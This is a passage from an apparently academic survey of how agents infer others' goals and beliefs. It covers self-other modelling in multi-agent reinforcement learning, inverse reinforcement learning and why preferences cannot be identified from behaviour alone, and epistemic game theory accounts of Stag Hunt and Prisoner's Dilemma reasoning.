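*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) builds this kind of inference into agents that learn by trial and error. Its method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), is for two-player games in which each player can see the whole board but not the other's goal. The players can't communicate, and each one's reward depends on both goals.

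Each agent has a neural network with two goal inputs, one for its own goal and one for its estimate of the other player's. To choose a move, the agent enters its own goal, its estimate and the board as seen from its own position. To interpret the other player's last move, it swaps the two goal inputs and enters the board as seen from the other player's position. Because the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same in both cases, the second output is what the agent itself would have done with the estimated goal from the other player's position.

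The estimate starts as a set of equal numbers, one for each possible goal. Suppose the other player moves left, and the network gave that move a probability of only 0.2 under the current estimate. The agent calculates how a small change in each number would affect this probability, then shifts the estimate in the direction that raises it. This is the kind of gradient step used to train neural networks, but it changes the estimated goal instead of the weights. In most of the experiments, the agent takes ten such steps after each observed move. On its next turn, it assumes the other player has the goal with the highest number. The weights change only at the end of a game, through ordinary reinforcement learning from the agent's own reward.

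*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes this as maximum-likelihood inference, meaning the agent looks for the goal that makes the observed actions most probable. Unlike the Bayesian simulator, a SOM agent acts on that goal alone, even if another explains the actions almost as well. But it doesn't need a second network to represent the other player.

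Exchanging the inputs also makes the agent interpret each of the other player's moves as if that player already knew the agent's goal, because the agent enters its true goal where the other player would have only an estimate. Early in a game, the other player usually doesn't know that goal.

Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with four alternatives. One received the other player's true goal as an input, to show how well an agent could do if it knew that goal. Another had no model of the other player. The remaining two learned to predict the other player's next action without representing a goal, one with an extra output on its main network and one with a separate network.

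In the coin game, two agents cooperate on an 8 × 8 grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent has a goal colour. Both receive the same reward, which is the square of the number of coins they collect in one agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the other agent's colour, minus the square of the number in the third. Collecting all twelve coins would earn them 16 + 16 − 16 = 16, while collecting only the eight in their goal colours would earn 32. Each agent therefore benefits from knowing its partner's colour.

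Agents using SOM earned more than agents using the three alternatives that weren't given the partner's true goal. They picked up significantly more coins in the partner's colour than in the useless one, though fewer than in their own. Agents using the three alternatives collected the partner's colour and the useless colour equally often. Two of these alternatives could predict the partner's next action about half the time, but this didn't help their agents work out which coins were worth collecting.

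In the recipe game, each agent has to collect the three items in its recipe, such as two suns and a star. The agents compete because their recipes overlap and there are only enough items for one to finish. Against the three alternatives that didn't know the other agent's true goal, SOM won about 75 to 80 percent of games and the alternatives won about 15 to 20 percent. SOM lost by a large margin to the agent that knew the true goal.

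The door game is also cooperative, but the players have different roles. Five doors on one side of the grid each hide a goal, and a door stays open only while someone stands on its switch on the other side. One player has to ignore its own goal, work out which door the other wants and stand on the matching switch. The other player goes to its goal and doesn't need to infer anything. Both earn a reward if either reaches its goal. Raileanu and colleagues drew the players from a pool of five and hid their identities, so that an agent couldn't learn to always play one role and recognise partners that played the other.

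SOM did better than the three alternatives on average, but by less than in the other games. An agent that has only walked to its own door learns little by asking what it would do in the place of a partner heading for a switch, so it has to become competent in both roles before its own policy is a useful model of the partner. The inference also took more moves in this game, and an agent that finds out late which switch to stand on may not reach it in time.

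Across the three games, the agents learned to identify the other player's goal about 60 to 80% of the time. Raileanu and colleagues counted an identification as correct only if it stayed correct until the end of the game, which excludes lucky guesses along the way. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of correct identifications came within the first five steps. Increasing the number of gradient steps per move from one to five improved performance in the coin game by 6.9%, but increasing it from ten to twenty added less than 0.45%.

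These results come from favourable conditions. There were only three, four or five possible goals, and the true one was always among them. The players had also learned the same games by the same kind of training, so an agent's own policy was likely to resemble the other's. Raileanu and colleagues left it to later work to test agents with different actions, reward functions, roles or strategies, and to model how the other player differs from the agent itself. They also hoped for agents that would perform well with partners they hadn't met in training.

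### What has replaced it

In much of the later work, agents no longer use their own policies to model others. According to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, recent systems mostly use a dedicated module trained to summarise what another agent is like, and its summary is an input to the main policy.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to SOM's fixed list of goals because in many environments nobody can supply one. They also doubt that any one kind of information captures an opponent's intentions in every environment. Predicting the next move helps in rock-paper-scissors, but chess also requires thinking about future positions. Their system, MIX, has four parts that learn to predict the opponent's actions, what the opponent can see, future states of the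 game, and the agent's own future rewards. The agent learns how much weight to give each part in a particular game.

MIX broadly matched or beat three earlier methods in simplified poker, a predator-prey game, a food-gathering game and a football scenario with six opponents. Predictions of the agent's own rewards were the most useful information in two of the games, but in poker, where the aim is to infer a hidden card, the opponent's observations and future states were more useful. All the methods did worse against opponents they hadn't trained with.

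MIX doesn't assume that the opponent resembles the agent, but it needs a varied set of opponents to train on, along with full records of what they saw and did during training. Its summary helps the agent play well in a game it has practised, but the agent can't extract an objective from it to predict what the opponent would do if the payoffs changed. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) stays closer to inferring goals. It describes an agent that uses only partial observations to estimate the opponent's intentions as a probability for each place on the map. The agent learns to make these estimates from what opponents later did.

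Other researchers keep Bayes' rule and the list of goals but use a language model to predict what the target would do under each goal. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) takes the probability of each action from a language model, adds up the evidence over time, and selects the combination of goal and beliefs that fits best. This avoids having to work out the policy for each candidate goal, which can mean solving a separate planning problem for each one.

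In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a person and a robot build a structure from coloured blocks. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicts which blocks a person with that picture would place. The model compares these predictions with what the person has done, and the robot updates the probability it gives each picture. Five graduate students took an average of 5.2 steps with this system, 6.4 with a version that didn't infer the person's picture, and 10.2 with a robot trained by reinforcement learning. The 10.2 average covers one finished structure and four that people gave up on in frustration.

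The sample is too small to tell whether goal inference made the difference between 5.2 and 6.4. The robot considered only four pictures, always including the right one, and updated its probabilities about twice per task. The third robot failed, although Mangalindan and colleagues had trained it alongside another policy of the same kind, and in simulation the two had finished all ten of their structures, in five steps on average. When paired with a language model instead, the same kind of policy finished none out of ten. It didn't use explicit simulation, so this isn't a direct test of SOM, but it suggests that success among agents trained together is weak evidence about how a method will do with other partners.

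### Why behaviour alone doesn't fix an objective

Inferring an agent's goal from a list of candidates is a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. The inverse problem is to find the reward function behind observed behaviour.

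Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, used inverse reinforcement learning to predict how people move through a busy junction on a university campus. Some people care more about avoiding collisions and others about arriving quickly, so the method fits a separate reward function to each person. On the densest data, it performed more than twice as well as a method that fits one function to everybody. When agents respond to one another, the observer also needs an assumption about what each expects the others to do. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) lists a method that infers the players' rewards in a game under several such assumptions.

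Chandra and colleagues also note the basic difficulty that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which behaviour is best. An observer can remove other ambiguities by watching the agent in enough different environments, provided it always acts optimally.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that may remain despite all of this. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a "planner" (a decision procedure). The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, the agent could ignore its rewards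 and follow a fixed routine.

Suppose the second hunter in the Stag Hunt is 90% sure that the first will hunt stag, but goes after hares every morning. The first hunter could explain this in at least four ways, and might tell them apart by waiting for the payoffs to change, for example because anyone who hunts stag alone can now earn $1.50 from mushrooms picked on the way.

| Decision procedure | Objective | Choice before the change | Choice after the change |
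|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case (maximin) | Own dollars | Hares | Stag |
| Highest expected value | Own dollars minus the other's | Hares | Hares |
| Lowest expected value | The other's dollars minus its own | Hares | Hares |
| Always hunt hares | None | Hares | Hares |

The mushrooms distinguish the maximin hunter from the other three. But no change in payoffs could distinguish the hunter that wants to finish ahead and decides well from the one that wants its neighbour to finish ahead and gets every decision wrong, because reversing both the objective and the procedure always leaves the behaviour the same.

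This last ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the hunter, because both explanations give the same forecast in every situation. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the hunter. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with this second case because they had in mind AI systems that would infer what people want and then act on it. The maximin hunter is a bigger problem for prediction. A simulator that maximises expected value would attribute that hunter's behaviour to a wish to finish ahead, and would get the forecast wrong as soon as the mushrooms came into season.

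Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify what an agent wants. Each explanation is a pair, an objective and a way of choosing actions, and they measure its complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The pair "follow this routine, want nothing" adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the objective and the way the agent pursues it adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't rule out the reversed objective either.

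A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases. For instance, experimenters have shown that thinking about irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for things. A full account would have to state how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This part of the argument is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human biases and the long history of failed attempts to define rationality. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. But neither point affects the result that an agent's objective can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. That result holds even for an observer who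 knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't help.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must assume something about the planner or the reward function that can't be learned from the observations. People often agree when they judge what others want, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

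The simulator assumes that the target makes decisions the same way it does. It can then predict what the target would do under each candidate objective and compare those predictions with what the target does. It needn't consider the possibility that the target gets every decision wrong, because it doesn't decide that way itself. But it will mistake differences in how the two agents decide for differences in what they want. A strong chess player who made this assumption and watched a beginner lose their queen in every game would have to conclude that the beginner wants to lose it.

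If we assume that an agent chooses noisily rather than perfectly, we can allow for an occasional mistake, such as a chess player losing a queen. This doesn't help much with mistakes that follow a pattern, because the agent is still assumed to choose correctly more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's mistakes do follow patterns.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified exactly which errors about the target's decision procedure still allow an observer with unlimited data to infer an adequate reward function. No error is allowed if the observer assumes that the target always acts optimally. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the exact probabilities wrong and still infer a reward function under which the same behaviour is best, provided that the target takes every available action some of the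 time and the best ones most often.

A stricter test is whether the inferred reward function ranks every possible policy correctly. This matters if circumstances might rule out the best policy. Boltzmann rationality passes this test only if the observer is wrong about nothing except the value of β. Getting β wrong is harmless in the long run because it only rescales the inferred rewards. An observer who believes that β is half its true value, for example, infers rewards twice as large.

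Skalse and Abate also found that the observer generally has to know exactly how actions change the world and exactly how much the target discounts future rewards. In 2022 they expected small errors in either to have small effects, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that the effects can be large. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for two that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for two that are exact opposites. If the observer has the discount rate even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one.

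To see why, suppose a target values a reward one step from now at 0.95 of its present value. A loan that gives it 950 now and takes back 1,000 at the next step is then worth nothing to it. Adding such a loan to its reward function, triggered when it enters a certain room, wouldn't change its behaviour, so an observer who believes the discount factor is 0.95 can't tell whether the loan is part of the objective. But if the true factor is 0.94, the repayment costs only 940 in present terms, and entering the room is worth 10. If everything else in the game is worth 1 or 2, an agent with this objective would go straight to the room. A larger loan would have the same effect with a smaller error in the discount factor.

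Small errors in observing the behaviour can do similar damage. A target with very weak preferences acts almost at random, whichever option it prefers. If the second hunter goes after stag with probability 0.501, an observer who estimates 0.499 will infer the opposite preference.

These are worst cases, and few real agents have goals like entering a room to take out an enormous loan. Restricting the reward functions under consideration, for example to a short list of goals, can exclude such cases. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper gives an example in which this works completely. If the target gets its reward only from one particular step, the discount factor doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so getting it wrong does no harm. Stepping onto a goal square is roughly this kind of objective, which may be one reason goal inference works fairly well in grid games.

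The restriction helps only if the true objective satisfies it. In the fork example, restricting the list to A and B made the problem easy to solve but produced near-certainty about the wrong goal. A longer list is more likely to contain the true objective, but it also contains more false ones that fit the same behaviour.

The observer can also use a rule to choose among the reward functions that fit. Chandra and colleagues use maximum entropy, which selects the model that matches the observed behaviour but otherwise leaves the agent's choices as random as possible. Having a single answer makes the calculation manageable. But the rule is a convention and gives the observer no further evidence that the agent has the objective it selects. Skalse and Abate found that, if the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, the only error a standard version of the rule tolerates is a wrong setting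 for the amount of randomness.

The observer can also use evidence besides the target's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research that learns the decision procedure from examples. This requires some cases where the objective is already known, and a procedure that carries over to cases where it is unknown. The observer can also ask the target. Mangalindan and colleagues' robot talks with its partner while they build, and can revise its estimate of the partner's picture based on what it hears. This works well between partners who both want to finish the same structure, but an opponent in the recipe game would have reason to lie.

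## Forming beliefs about other players in epistemic game theory

The methods in the previous sections mostly learn about a target from its past choices. Two hunters who meet for the first time, and will hunt together only once, have no past choices to learn from. Each knows the payoffs and knows the other is thinking about the same problem. Epistemic game theory, which emerged in the 1980s, studies what players in this position can believe about each other and what they will do as a result. In this field, a player is rational if they choose an option with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs, however odd those beliefs are.

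### Types and belief hierarchies

The second hunter's choice depends on what it expects the first to do, which depends on what it thinks the first expects, and so on. A player's beliefs at every level form an infinite sequence called a belief hierarchy.

In 1967 John Harsanyi found a compact way to describe such hierarchies. Each player has one of several types, and each type assigns a probability to every combination of the other player's type and choice. Because the other player's types have beliefs too, one can work out any level of the hierarchy from a small table. The types of all the players together make up a type space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example whose numbers also work for the Stag Hunt. The first hunter has one type and the second has two, one confident and one doubtful that the first will choose A, the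 stag.

| Second hunter's type | Its belief that the first will choose A | Its better option | First hunter's probability for this type choosing A | First hunter's probability for this type choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 | A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 0.2 | B | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first hunter expects the second to choose A with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Since this is above one half, the first hunter is rational if it chooses A. It also thinks the second is equally likely to be confident or doubtful, which is a belief about a belief.

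But the first hunter doesn't believe that the second is rational. A doubtful hunter should choose B, yet the first hunter gives a probability of 0.4 to the second being doubtful and choosing A. If it moved that 0.4 to B, it would expect A with a probability of only 0.5, and A and B would be worth the same to it. A type has to assign probabilities to combinations of choice and belief because, with separate probabilities for each, the first hunter couldn't tell whether the second's choice made sense given the second's beliefs.

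### Common belief in rationality

Players have common belief in rationality if they all believe that they are all rational, all believe that they all believe this, and so on without end. Believing something here means giving it probability 1.

An option is strictly dominated if some other option, or a random mixture of options, has a higher expected payoff whatever the other players do. A rational player never chooses such an option. A player who believes that the others are rational can therefore delete the others' dominated options, then look for any of her own that are dominated in the smaller game. If rationality is common belief, the players can continue until no dominated options remain. In the encyclopedia's example, Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column.

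| | Bob chooses *l* | Bob chooses *c* | Bob chooses *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses *x*** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses *y*** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann chooses *z*** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Ann can earn 4 from *z* only if Bob chooses *r*, which always earns him less than *l*. If Ann believes that Bob is rational, she can delete *r*. Without *r*, *z* earns her nothing and *x* always earns her more, so she deletes *z* too. If Bob believes that Ann has worked this out, he no longer expects her to choose *z*, which would earn him 4 if he chose *l*.

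According to the theorem, rational players whose rationality is common belief choose only options that survive this process. Conversely, for every surviving combination of options, there is a type space in which such players choose it.

Four combinations survive here. In one of them, Ann chooses *x* because she expects *l*, and Bob chooses *c* because he expects *y*. Both are rational, but each is wrong about the other, and both get 1 instead of 3. Common belief in rationality therefore doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's. In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger found conditions that do guarantee one. Dhami and al-Nowaihi call these conditions extremely demanding in *Evidential equilibria* (2013). The players must know each other's payoffs, know that they are all rational, start from the same prior probabilities, and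 have common knowledge of what each of them expects the others to do.

### Where do a player's beliefs come from?

Neither option in the Stag Hunt is dominated, so the theorem allows a hunter to choose either one and to be certain of either choice by the other hunter. To decide, a hunter still needs some belief about what the other will do.

In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player should treat an opponent's choice much like any other uncertain event, by assigning it a subjective probability and choosing the best option given that probability. They suggested looking to cognitive psychology to learn where these prior beliefs come from. Harsanyi replied in the same issue of *Management Science*. In his view, game theory is about players who expect each other to act rationally, so game theorists should work out which probabilities are rational to have. Aumann later took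 a similar position, building the expectation of rationality into the players' priors by assuming common belief in rationality and a common prior.

Larrouy and Lecouteux object that this doesn't explain how a player forms a belief. The theorist starts from a combination of choices and constructs beliefs that would make those choices rational. If both hunters go after stag, the theorist can say that each expected the other to hunt stag, and if both go after hares, that each expected the other to hunt hares. Both accounts are consistent, but neither helps a hunter who hasn't decided yet, because the hunter would need to know their own choice before working out their belief.

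They agree with Kadane and Larkey that the answer has to come from psychology, but also accept Harsanyi's demand that a player's beliefs allow for the other player's rationality. They try to satisfy both requirements with simulation.

### Attributing beliefs and attributing a rule

Larrouy and Lecouteux describe a simulator with two conditions. The condition on beliefs is:

Bᵢ(*E*) and Uᵢⱼ(*E*) ⇒ Bᵢⱼ(*E*)

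Bᵢ(*E*) means that player *i* believes *E*, and Bᵢⱼ(*E*) means that *i* believes that *j* believes *E*. Uᵢⱼ(*E*) means that *i* is uncertain whether *j* believes *E*, believing neither that *j* does nor that *j* doesn't. If *i* believes *E* and has no view about whether *j* believes it, *i* assumes that *j* does.

The condition on rules concerns how the other player chooses. Suppose that *j* can take the actions *A*ⱼ, which have the consequences *K*ⱼ, and has the objective *u*ⱼ. Let *f* be the rule that *i* would use if *i* had to choose in *j*'s place. Then:

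cᵢ(*A*ⱼ, *K*ⱼ, *u*ⱼ) = *f*(*A*ⱼ, *K*ⱼ, *u*ⱼ) ⇒ Bᵢ[cⱼ(*A*ⱼ, *K*ⱼ, *u*ⱼ) = *f*(*A*ⱼ, *K*ⱼ, *u*ⱼ)]

Here cᵢ and cⱼ are the choices that *i* and *j* would make if they faced *j*'s problem. In words, you expect the other player to pursue their objective the way you would pursue it for them. A player who maximises expected dollars therefore expects the other to do the same.

The condition on beliefs has a strong consequence, their proposition 1. Suppose Ann believes that a bridge is closed and has no view about Bob's beliefs at any level. She assumes that Bob believes it too, so she now believes that they both believe it. She has no view about whether Bob shares this new belief, so she attributes it to him as well. She now believes that they both believe that they both believe it, and she can repeat the step indefinitely. She ends up believing that it is common belief between them that the bridge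 is closed, even though Bob may never have heard of the bridge.

If Bob does believe that the bridge is closed, and reasons about Ann in the same way, then the closure really is common belief. Larrouy and Lecouteux use this to weaken the standard assumption that players have common knowledge of the payoffs, which seems a lot to ask of anyone. If the players simulate each other, each only needs to know the payoffs. They don't have to hold infinitely many beliefs, only to be able to produce the next one when they need it.

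### Massaging beliefs until they fit

The players still need beliefs about each other's choices. Larrouy and Lecouteux borrow the economist Ken Binmore's idea of "massaging" beliefs. A person starts with gut feelings about what they would believe in various circumstances, notices that these don't fit together, and revises them until they do.

In Larrouy and Lecouteux's version, a player imagines what they would believe after making each possible choice. Suppose Ann is one of the hunters. She is torn between stag, which has the highest possible payoff, and hares, which have the better worst case, and she doesn't know what will decide her choice. If she finds herself choosing stag, she can infer that something has made her optimistic. Because she uses her own mind to simulate Bob, she supposes that the same thing is probably affecting him. She therefore expects Bob to make the same choice she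 does.

This is an action-dependent belief, meaning a belief about another player's choice that changes with the choice one is considering. To hold it, Ann only has to think that her choice and Bob's have a common cause, not that hers influences his.

A massaged belief hierarchy is the belief hierarchy of a player who maximises expected payoff and satisfies both conditions for simulation. Larrouy and Lecouteux show that such a hierarchy has two features. First, it repeats itself, so what Ann believes Bob will do is also what she thinks he thinks she believes he will do, and so on at higher levels. Second, each player's behaviour, as Ann imagines it, earns that player the highest expected payoff given how the other behaves. This behaviour can be conditional, such as "cooperate if the other does".

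They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns one dollar more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, and by the theorem above rational players will both defect, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Larrouy and Lecouteux test five belief hierarchies that Ann might have.

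| What Ann thinks Bob will do | What she thinks Bob expects her to do | Outcomes that fit both | Does the hierarchy survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Always defect | Both defect | Yes |
| Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Both cooperate | No |
| Cooperate only if she does | Cooperate only if he does | Both cooperate, or both defect | Yes, if they are certain to cooperate |
| Always defect | Cooperate only if he does | Both defect | No |
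| Cooperate only if she defects | Cooperate only if he does | None | No |

If Ann thinks that both of them always defect, she can explain why Bob would defect. He gets 1 by defecting against a player who always defects, and 0 by cooperating. The same reasoning explains why he would expect her to defect, so the hierarchy survives.

If she thinks both players always cooperate, she can't explain why Bob cooperates, because he could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting against someone certain to cooperate. She therefore has to revise her beliefs.

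If each cooperates exactly when the other does, they both cooperate with some probability α and both defect with probability 1 − α. The matching alone doesn't determine α. Each player's expected payoff is 2α + (1 − α) = 1 + α. If α is less than 1, Bob would do better to always cooperate, because Ann would match him and he would be sure to get 2. Ann would then have to revise her beliefs about him. If α is 1, Bob already gets 2 and can't improve on it, so the hierarchy needs no revision.

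Now suppose that Ann thinks Bob always defects, but also thinks he expects her to match whatever he does. By his own beliefs, defecting would get him 1 and cooperating would get him 2. Ann can't make sense of his choice to defect, so the hierarchy fails.

In the last hierarchy, Bob does the opposite of what Ann does and expects her to do the same as him. This is impossible, because their choices would have to be both different and the same.

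Two of the five hierarchies can lead to certain cooperation, one in which both players always cooperate and one in which they match each other. Only the matching one survives, because in it Ann believes that Bob would defect if she did. She is also certain that she won't defect, so the case for cooperating depends on a belief about something that never happens. If both players do cooperate, neither will find out whether the belief was true.

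### How much the model allows

A subjective belief equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player correctly predicts what the others do and has a massaged belief hierarchy under which their own choice is best. Larrouy and Lecouteux prove two results about which combinations meet these conditions.

Every Nash equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random is a subjective belief equilibrium (proposition 4). Each player expects the others to play their parts in the equilibrium no matter what, and cannot do better than by playing their own part.

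The same is true of any combination of choices that Pareto-dominates a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is better for at least one player and worse for none (proposition 5). To prove this, Larrouy and Lecouteux give each player an action-dependent belief that the others will play their parts in the better combination if the player does too, and their parts in the Nash equilibrium otherwise. A player who departs from the better combination then expects at most the Nash payoff, so nobody has a reason to do so.

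The Prisoner's Dilemma has two subjective belief equilibria, mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The outcomes in which only one player cooperates don't qualify, because the cooperator gets 0 and could have guaranteed at least 1 by defecting.

Games with more options can have far more subjective belief equilibria. Suppose Ann and Bob each put a whole number of dollars, from 0 to 10, into a fund that grows by half before they split it equally. Each dollar returns only 75 cents to the contributor, so in the only Nash equilibrium neither contributes anything. But both players do at least as well as in that equilibrium if neither contributes more than three times as much as the other. This is true of 77 of the 121 possible combinations, and all 77 are subjective belief equilibria. In one of them, Ann puts in $10, Bob puts in $4, and each gets back $10.50.

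Players who massage their beliefs separately may also end up with different ones. If Ann decides that people reciprocate and Bob decides that people give best replies, she cooperates, he defects, and she gets nothing. Larrouy and Lecouteux accept this and argue that pure deduction can't settle most games, so economists should study how social norms and shared experience shape people's initial gut feelings. This seems right, but their answer to Kadane and Larkey is then only partial, because simulation rules out some beliefs, and which of the rest a player adopts depends on those initial feelings.

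### The dispute about twins

Proposition 5 allows cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the theorem about dominated options rules it out. The two results are consistent because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the theorem holds only if each player believes that the others' choices don't depend on their own.

Larrouy and Lecouteux express this difference with a condition called ratifiability. Let *p*(*b* | *a*) be the probability that Bob chooses *b* if Ann chooses *a*, according to Ann, and let π(*a*, *b*) be her payoff. Her choice *a*\* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *a*:

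Σ *p*(*b* | *a*\*) π(*a*\*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*\*) π(*a*, *b*)

The sums are over Bob's options. But if Ann only has to maximise her expected payoff, the condition is:

Σ *p*(*b* | *a*\*) π(*a*\*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) π(*a*, *b*)

The two conditions differ only on the right-hand side. To check whether a choice is ratifiable, Ann asks whether she would rather switch, given what she expects of Bob after making that choice. To maximise her expected payoff, she also considers how her expectations would change if she switched.

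Suppose Ann thinks that Bob's choice will match hers with probability *q*, whatever she does. Cooperating is worth 2*q* to her, and defecting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if *q* is above 0.75. But cooperating is never ratifiable, because once she has decided to cooperate, she expects Bob to cooperate with probability *q*, and given that, she would get a dollar more by defecting.

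People who defend cooperation often argue that two rational players in identical positions must make the same choice. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. Dhami and al-Nowaihi quote a version of this argument that Anatol Rapoport gave in 1966. He reasons that if I conclude that I should cooperate, the other player will conclude the same, and then I will be tempted to defect. But if I give in, so will they, and we will both be worse off. I should therefore cooperate.

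Binmore calls this the "fallacy of the twins". He argues that it would make sense only if Ann could in effect force Bob to choose something by choosing it herself. If two rational players reason the same way, they do so because the same conclusion is rational for both, and each could still have reasoned differently.

Larrouy and Lecouteux reply that Binmore has built his conclusion into his definition of rationality. Binmore assumes that a rational player gives the best reply to a fixed belief about the other player. But maximising expected payoff doesn't require the belief to be fixed, so a player whose beliefs about the other depend on her own action can be rational and cooperate. This answers the charge that cooperation is incoherent, but it doesn't give Ann a good reason to believe that Bob's choice is correlated with hers.

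In Larrouy and Lecouteux's story, only the common cause links her choice to Bob's. When she chooses stag, she learns that she is optimistic and infers that Bob probably is too. But if she can notice her optimism before she chooses, she learns nothing new about Bob from her choice. She should then hold the same expectation about him whichever option she takes, and choose the best reply to it. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. It fails for their player only because she doesn't know what tips her own decisions.

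Their model also has a problem with causal independence. They say that a player can have action-dependent beliefs while knowing that her choice has no influence on the other's. But in a note they accept that proposition 5 would fail if the players had a common belief that their choices were causally independent. Two people who choose at the same time in separate rooms would normally both believe this. By proposition 1, if neither has a view about the other's beliefs, it is then common belief between them. Simulation would therefore take away the cooperation it was supposed to explain. (Agents that are in fact copies of each other are a different case, which comes later.)

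Action-dependent beliefs could still describe how people think, even if the beliefs are unjustified. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they knew the other had cooperated. This is hard to explain if people cooperate out of kindness, since they should be at least as kind to a known cooperator. The result makes sense if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, because they no longer need that evidence once they know what the other player chose.

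### Evidential equilibria

Dhami and al-Nowaihi also use action-dependent beliefs to explain cooperation. They call this way of thinking evidential reasoning and regard it as a heuristic or bias, without claiming that the beliefs are rational.

In Dhami and al-Nowaihi's model, each player *i* has a social projection function, *P*ᵢ, which gives what *i* expects the others to do for each strategy σᵢ that *i* might adopt. If the expectation is the same for every strategy, the player uses causal reasoning. If the player expects the others to choose the same strategy as the player does, *P*ᵢ is the identity function. An evidential equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy maximises their payoff, πᵢ(σᵢ, *P*ᵢ(σᵢ)). The equilibrium is consistent if everyone's expectations are correct. They work through four cases of the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the same payoffs as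 Larrouy and Lecouteux.

| What Ann expects from Bob | What Bob expects from Ann | Equilibrium | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as she does | The same as he does | Both cooperate | Both |
| The same as she does | Cooperation, whatever he does | Ann cooperates, Bob defects | Only Bob |
| The opposite of what she does | The opposite of what he does | Both defect | Neither |
| Defection, whatever she does | Defection, whatever he does | Both defect | Both |

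They describe the third pair as causal reasoners, but the functions they give for these players depend on the player's own choice. A fixed expectation of cooperation would lead to the same result. The fourth case is the Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a consistent evidential equilibrium between players with fixed expectations.

The second case isn't a subjective belief equilibrium, because Ann is wrong about Bob. Dhami and al-Nowaihi allow it because their players have no beliefs about beliefs, so Ann doesn't need to explain why Bob would match her. This makes their model simpler and lets it describe people's mistakes as well as their successes. But almost any outcome is an evidential equilibrium for some projection functions, so the model makes predictions only when combined with evidence about which functions people use. Dhami and al-Nowaihi think some people use causal reasoning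 and others use the identity function, at least with players they see as like-minded.

That mixture fits the finding that about half of people cooperate in many experiments. The beliefs people report fit it less well. Cooperators think that others will cooperate with a probability of 0.6 to 0.7, and defectors think that others will defect with about the same probability. If we treat these figures as one person's action-dependent beliefs, *q* is at most 0.7. Cooperating is then worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6, so this person should defect. Reducing the 3 that a lone defector earns would lower the threshold for *q*, but never below two thirds. Comparing two groups of people isn't the same as asking one person what they would expect in each case, so the test is a rough one. Still, the identity function requires a *q* of 1, which is much stronger than the reported beliefs. (A later section covers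 experiments on how far people project.)

### The other player's objective is an input

None of these accounts explains how a player works out what the other wants. In the condition on rules, the objective *u*ⱼ appears on both sides, so Ann needs Bob's objective before she can apply the condition. Larrouy and Lecouteux take the objective from the payoff table by assuming that each player wants as many dollars as possible.

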